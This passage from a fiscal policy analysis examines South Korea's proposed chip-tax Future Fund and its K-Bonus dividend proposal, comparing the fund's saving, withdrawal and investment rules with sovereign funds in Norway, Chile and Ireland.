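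Some analysts calculated that 20 percent of the fund's 38.97 trillion won in program spending would be about 7.8 trillion won, enough to pay everyone in the country around 150,000 won ($114). For a couple with a monthly income of 5 million won, a 2.1 percent loss of purchasing power amounts to 105,000 won a month, so their two payments would make up for about three months of that loss.

The People Power Party called the proposal a cash handout to win votes in the next general election. Its spokesperson, Park Choong-kwon, described the K-Bonus as "a bill sent to future generations." He also argued that it would work against the central bank, which had raised its benchmark interest rate to 3.25 percent in late November, its third increase in half a year. He said that giving people more money to spend while the bank was trying to slow inflation would leave ordinary people paying higher prices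 and more interest.

A single payment of 7.8 trillion won would be about a quarter of one percent of GDP, so its effect on prices would probably be small. Retail sales are also weak, so people could buy somewhat more without pushing up prices. Park's objection would be stronger if the government repeated the payment or added further spending to a budget that is already growing by 13.3 percent.

Rhie Sang-min, a senior research fellow at the Fiscal Reform Institute, said the government could not use the 20 percent rule to fund the K-Bonus. The rule lets the government raise or lower the budgets of programs that the National Assembly has already approved. The 2027 plan contains no national dividend, so the government has no budget to raise. Rhie is probably the same researcher who warned in August, under the spelling Lee Sang-min, that the fund would reward bad forecasts.

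The reserve of 129.2 trillion won does not solve this problem. Rhie said the government could transfer money from it to the general account but needed the National Assembly's approval to spend that money on a new program. The government would therefore have to propose a supplementary budget, as Kwon had suggested.

The Democratic Party has enough votes to pass one. A single payment of 150,000 won to everyone would use about 6 percent of the reserve. An annual payment would raise the cost of the fund's programs by a fifth, and without new revenue the reserve would last 2.8 years instead of 3.3.

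## How the design compares with funds in Norway, Chile and Ireland

Other governments have had to decide how much of the revenue from a boom to save and when to spend it. Norway has been saving its oil revenue since 1996. Chile saved part of its copper income in the 2000s and drew on it in two recessions. Ireland created two funds in 2024 to save part of the corporate tax it collects from multinationals.

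Ireland's revenue most resembles South Korea's. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, an independent budget watchdog, estimated that three companies paid about 43 percent of Ireland's corporate tax in 2022, or roughly 12 percent of all taxes. Samsung and SK hynix are expected to pay 58 percent of Korean corporate tax in 2027, or 21 percent of national taxes, so Korea would depend more heavily on fewer companies.

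| | South Korea | Norway | Chile | Ireland (larger fund) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the gain | Domestic taxes above a ten-year trend | All the state's net oil and gas revenue | Surplus when copper prices and growth beat long-run estimates | No calculation |
| Payments in | By formula for above-trend revenue; optional for excess revenue | Automatic | Required by law when enough surplus remains | 0.8 percent of GDP a year until 2035, less in a downturn if parliament agrees |
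| Limit on withdrawals | Yearly vote, with no fixed trigger or ceiling | Yearly vote, with an expected real return of 3 percent as the guide | No fixed ceiling; a separate rule limits spending | No withdrawals before 2041 |
| Where the money goes | Programs at home; reserve in deposits, bonds and possibly shares | Abroad only | Abroad | Mainly abroad |
| Borrowing meanwhile | About 95 trillion won for the general account in 2027 | Not to cover the budget | Little during the copper boom, heavily since | Budget surpluses from 2022 to 2024 |

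### How each country decides what to save

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and owns stakes in many oil fields. All of the state's net oil and gas revenue goes into the Government Pension Fund Global. The government treats all of this revenue as proceeds from selling a resource that will run out, so it does not have to work out which part is temporary.

Unlike Norway's oil production, chipmaking does not use up a national deposit, and the chipmakers will keep paying tax for as long as they make a profit. Korea therefore has less reason than Norway to save all the revenue. Its reason for saving is that chip profits can collapse within a year, as they did in 2023.

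Chile tries to separate lasting revenue from temporary revenue, as Korea does. Since 2001 it has followed a structural budget rule, and a law of 2006 created its stabilization fund. Outside experts estimate the average copper price over the next ten years and the economy's trend growth. The finance ministry then calculates what the state would collect under those conditions:

spending limit = revenue at the long-run copper price and trend growth − target surplus

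Suppose revenue under those conditions would be 80 and the target surplus is 1, so the government can spend 79. If a copper boom raises actual revenue to 100, the government saves 21. If a slump cuts revenue to 65, it can still spend 79 and cover the other 14 from savings or borrowing. The Korean benchmark sets no such limit on spending.

Chile's estimates also show how a long boom changes the benchmark. For the 2006 budget, the experts put the long-run copper price at $0.99 a pound, while the market price that year averaged about $3.05, so the rule treated two-thirds of the price as temporary. For the 2013 budget, they estimated $3.06 when the market price was about $3.32, so only 8 percent counted as temporary. The experts were probably right to raise their estimate, because copper never went back to a dollar. But the estimate took seven years to get close to the market price. If Korea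 resets its benchmark to the latest receipts each year, the benchmark could exceed revenue in two years.

Korea could copy Chile's use of outside experts more easily than their calculation. A pound of copper is the same product every year, so its past prices are a reasonable guide to future prices. The cost of storing a given amount of data falls as chips improve, so a ten-year average of memory prices would be of little use. A Korean panel would have to estimate the chipmakers' normal profits instead, which is much harder.

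Ireland avoids the calculation by paying a fixed share of GDP into its larger fund, the Future Ireland Fund. The fund receives 0.8 percent of GDP each year from 2024 to 2035, whether or not corporate tax revenue is unusually high. The same share of Korea's GDP would be about 25 trillion won a year, and at that rate Korea would need eight years to reach the starting size of its own Future Fund. A fixed payment is easy to check and hard to manipulate, but it leaves most of a large windfall in the ordinary budget, where the government can spend it.

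Ireland and South Korea also face different risks. Irish corporate tax revenue more than tripled between 2015 and 2022, largely because foreign multinationals booked more profit there. A change in American tax law, or a company's decision to move its patents, could permanently reduce that revenue. Samsung and SK hynix have their headquarters and most of their chip factories in Korea, so Korea is less likely to lose their taxes to another country, but the amount they pay is more likely to rise and fall with chip prices.

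### When the money can come out

Norway's guideline limits spending from the fund, on average over the business cycle, to its expected real return, or return after inflation, according to Oil and Gas 360's *Norway to boost spending from Its $2 trillion oil fund in 2026* (2025). The government has estimated this return at 3 percent since 2017. If the estimate is right, the fund can pay out that amount every year and keep its purchasing power.

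Norway's government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, or 2.7 percent of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). These figures imply a fund of about 22.5 trillion kroner, 3 percent of which would be 676 billion. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister who presented the budget, led the government that introduced the spending rule in 2001.

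Korea's programs will use 39 trillion won in 2027, or 19 percent of the Future Fund. With the money for reducing bond issuance, housing and other purposes, 36 percent of the fund will be spent or committed within its first year. A 3 percent limit like Norway's would allow Korea to spend only 6 trillion won of the fund, less than 1 percent of the Korean budget.

But Norway can rely on its fund's returns because the fund is enormous. The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* puts spending from the fund in 2026 at 12.6 percent of the mainland economy, which excludes oil and gas. Korea's entire Future Fund is worth about 6.4 percent of Korean GDP. A fund that small can pay for large programs only by spending its capital, so a 3 percent rule would make it a modest endowment.

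Norway also shows that a fund can pay for permanent services. The Norwegian Government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* proposed to cover 26.8 percent of budget spending from the fund. Norway's approach is safer than paying for a rural basic income from chip taxes, because the money comes from returns on investments around the world. But if the fund lost a quarter of its value, the 608.4 billion kroner planned for 2027 would be 3.6 percent of what remained, and the government would have to hold down spending for years or breach the guideline.

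So far, Norway's government has stayed somewhat below the limit. In *The National Budget 2026*, it planned to withdraw less than the expected return and to increase underlying spending by 1 percent. No law requires it to follow the guideline, which lasts because the main parties support it. Korea's parties have no such agreement about the Future Fund.

Chile's stabilization fund has looser withdrawal rules than Norway's. The government can use it to cover a deficit, repay debt or pay into a separate pension reserve. By the end of 2008 the fund held about $20 billion. Copper had just fallen from around $4 a pound to less than $1.40, and in 2009 the government withdrew $9.3 billion to help pay for a stimulus program and replace lost revenue. The economy shrank by just over 1 percent that year and grew by almost 6 percent the next. The fund was not the only reason for the rebound, since copper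 prices also recovered quickly, but it let Chile raise spending in a recession without borrowing the full cost.

The fund's second test was the pandemic, when Chile withdrew about $10 billion. By the end of 2021 only about $2.5 billion was left. Governments had also weakened the spending rule. They cut the target surplus from 1 percent of GDP to zero by 2009 and have mostly aimed for deficits since. In 2024 the structural deficit was more than 3 percent of GDP, against a target of 1.9 percent. The fund provided money in both crises as intended, but without surpluses Chile had little to refill it with.

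Korea's government, like Chile's, can draw on its reserve without waiting for a defined downturn, which is the weak point in both designs. Chile at least had a rule that made it state how much it could spend, which Korea lacks. *국힘 "162조 미래대응기금은 '李 저수지'⋯법안 철회해야* (김, 2026) reported that in September the People Power Party complained that the government wanted to pass the law before deciding how the reserve would be invested and who would be responsible for losses. The party also objected that the budget minister would both run the fund and chair the council that reviews its management. It asked for a legal limit on the fund's size and an end date. Norway's fund has neither, and a size limit would do little to prevent bad withdrawals.

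Ireland has stricter rules for its larger fund, which is meant to help with the cost of an aging population and cannot pay anything out before 2041. The smaller Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund is closer to Korea's reserve. It receives 2 billion euros a year until 2030, and in a serious downturn the government can use up to a quarter of it in a year to keep public construction going. The same limit would let Korea take about 32 trillion won from its reserve in the first year of a slump, somewhat less than the fund's programs cost. Korea's government would still have to judge whether a downturn was serious enough, but it could not empty the reserve in a single year.

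Ireland has undone such a lock before. In 2001 it started a pension reserve fund that was to receive 1 percent of national income each year and pay nothing out until 2025. After Ireland's banks failed, parliament changed the law in 2009, and over the next few years the government put 20.7 billion euros of the fund into Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland. The savings were useful in an emergency, but they did not pay the pensions they were meant for. A Korean government with a majority could change the Future Fund's rules just as quickly, although it would at least need a public vote in parliament.

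### Borrowing while saving

Norway puts money into its fund only when the whole budget, including oil revenue, has a surplus. The state still sells bonds, mainly to finance student loans, housing loans and other lending, but it does not borrow to build up the fund. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the state for the first time took more out of the fund than it put in.

Chile also saved from surpluses. In 2007 its budget surplus was almost 8 percent of GDP, and government debt fell to about 4 percent of GDP. Ireland ran surpluses when it created its funds, though the fiscal council has warned that it would have run deficits without the unusual corporate tax receipts.

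Unlike the other three countries, Korea is expected to run a small deficit in 2027, even after counting the fund's saving. This supports the scholars who wanted the government to reach a surplus before saving in a fund. But Chile's experience shows that a reserve is useful when revenue falls, and a country that waited for a full surplus might have nothing to draw on. The comparison therefore supports a smaller reserve and less borrowing more than it supports no reserve.

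### Investing at home or abroad

Norway invests all of its oil fund abroad. The fund is almost five times the size of the mainland economy, and spending even a small part of it at home too quickly would raise prices and wages and draw workers away from other export industries. Buying foreign assets also spreads risk. Norwegian tax revenue already depends on oil, so the fund gains little from owning more of the Norwegian economy.

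The same argument applies to Korean chips, because shares in Samsung and SK hynix would lose value just as the fund's tax income fell. Foreign assets can gain value in won at such times, because the won often falls when exports collapse. In 2008, for example, the dollar rose by about a third against the won.

Here is what could happen to the 129.2 trillion won reserve in an invented chip slump. Korean shares fall by 35 percent, world shares by 25 percent, and the dollar gains 15 percent against the won:

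| Reserve invested in | Value after the slump (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| Korean shares | 84 |
| World shares | 111 |
| Korean deposits and short-term bonds | 129 |
| Foreign short-term bonds | 149 |

The gap between the first and last rows would pay for more than a year and a half of the fund's programs. World shares do worse than bonds because the slump would probably start with AI companies, which make up a large part of stock markets everywhere. The Norwegian fund's biggest holdings in recent years have been American technology companies, so copying its portfolio would leave Korea exposed to an AI slump. Chile's stabilization fund held mostly foreign government bonds and deposits in 2008 and kept its value through the crash.

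Foreign bonds would lose value in won if the boom continued and the currency rose, although the government would then still be collecting chip taxes. Moving the whole reserve abroad would mean buying almost $100 billion of foreign currency. Doing that quickly would weaken the won and make imports more expensive while the central bank was already raising interest rates to curb inflation.

Spending at home has a different purpose from buying foreign bonds to earn interest. It can pay to train engineers or connect factories to the grid. Some public investments are worth far more than their financial return because private companies cannot easily make them. Suppose a 1 trillion won power line lets a factory that adds 5 trillion won a year to the economy open one year earlier. The line would repay the country several times over. But if falling chip prices led the company to postpone the factory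 by five years, the line would bring almost no benefit in that time.

The government can also invest at home without investing in chips. Its seven priority fields include quantum technology, aerospace and nuclear fusion, according to The Korea Times. These fields depend far less on memory prices than chipmaking does, and schools and housing depend on them even less. The growth engines account made up only 8.7 percent of the fund in the September plan, 여 reported, and makes up about 7 percent in the final budget. Most of the fund's direct exposure to chips will therefore depend on how the government invests the reserve.

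The case for putting more public money into the chip industry itself is weaker. Norway takes most of the profit from its oil, so the state has to decide where to invest it. Korea leaves most of the chip profits with Samsung and SK hynix, which already plan to spend well over 1,000 trillion won on domestic factories. The country will therefore be heavily invested in memory chips whatever the fund does.

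Norway and Ireland keep domestic investment in separate funds. The Government Pension Fund Norway, which is much smaller than the oil fund, mostly buys Norwegian shares and bonds. Ireland turned what remained of its old pension reserve into a fund that invests in Irish businesses and infrastructure. For domestic investment, Korea has the National Growth Fund and a planned sovereign wealth fund. It could keep the Future Fund's programs at home and gradually move part of the reserve into safe foreign assets without taking money from either of those two funds.
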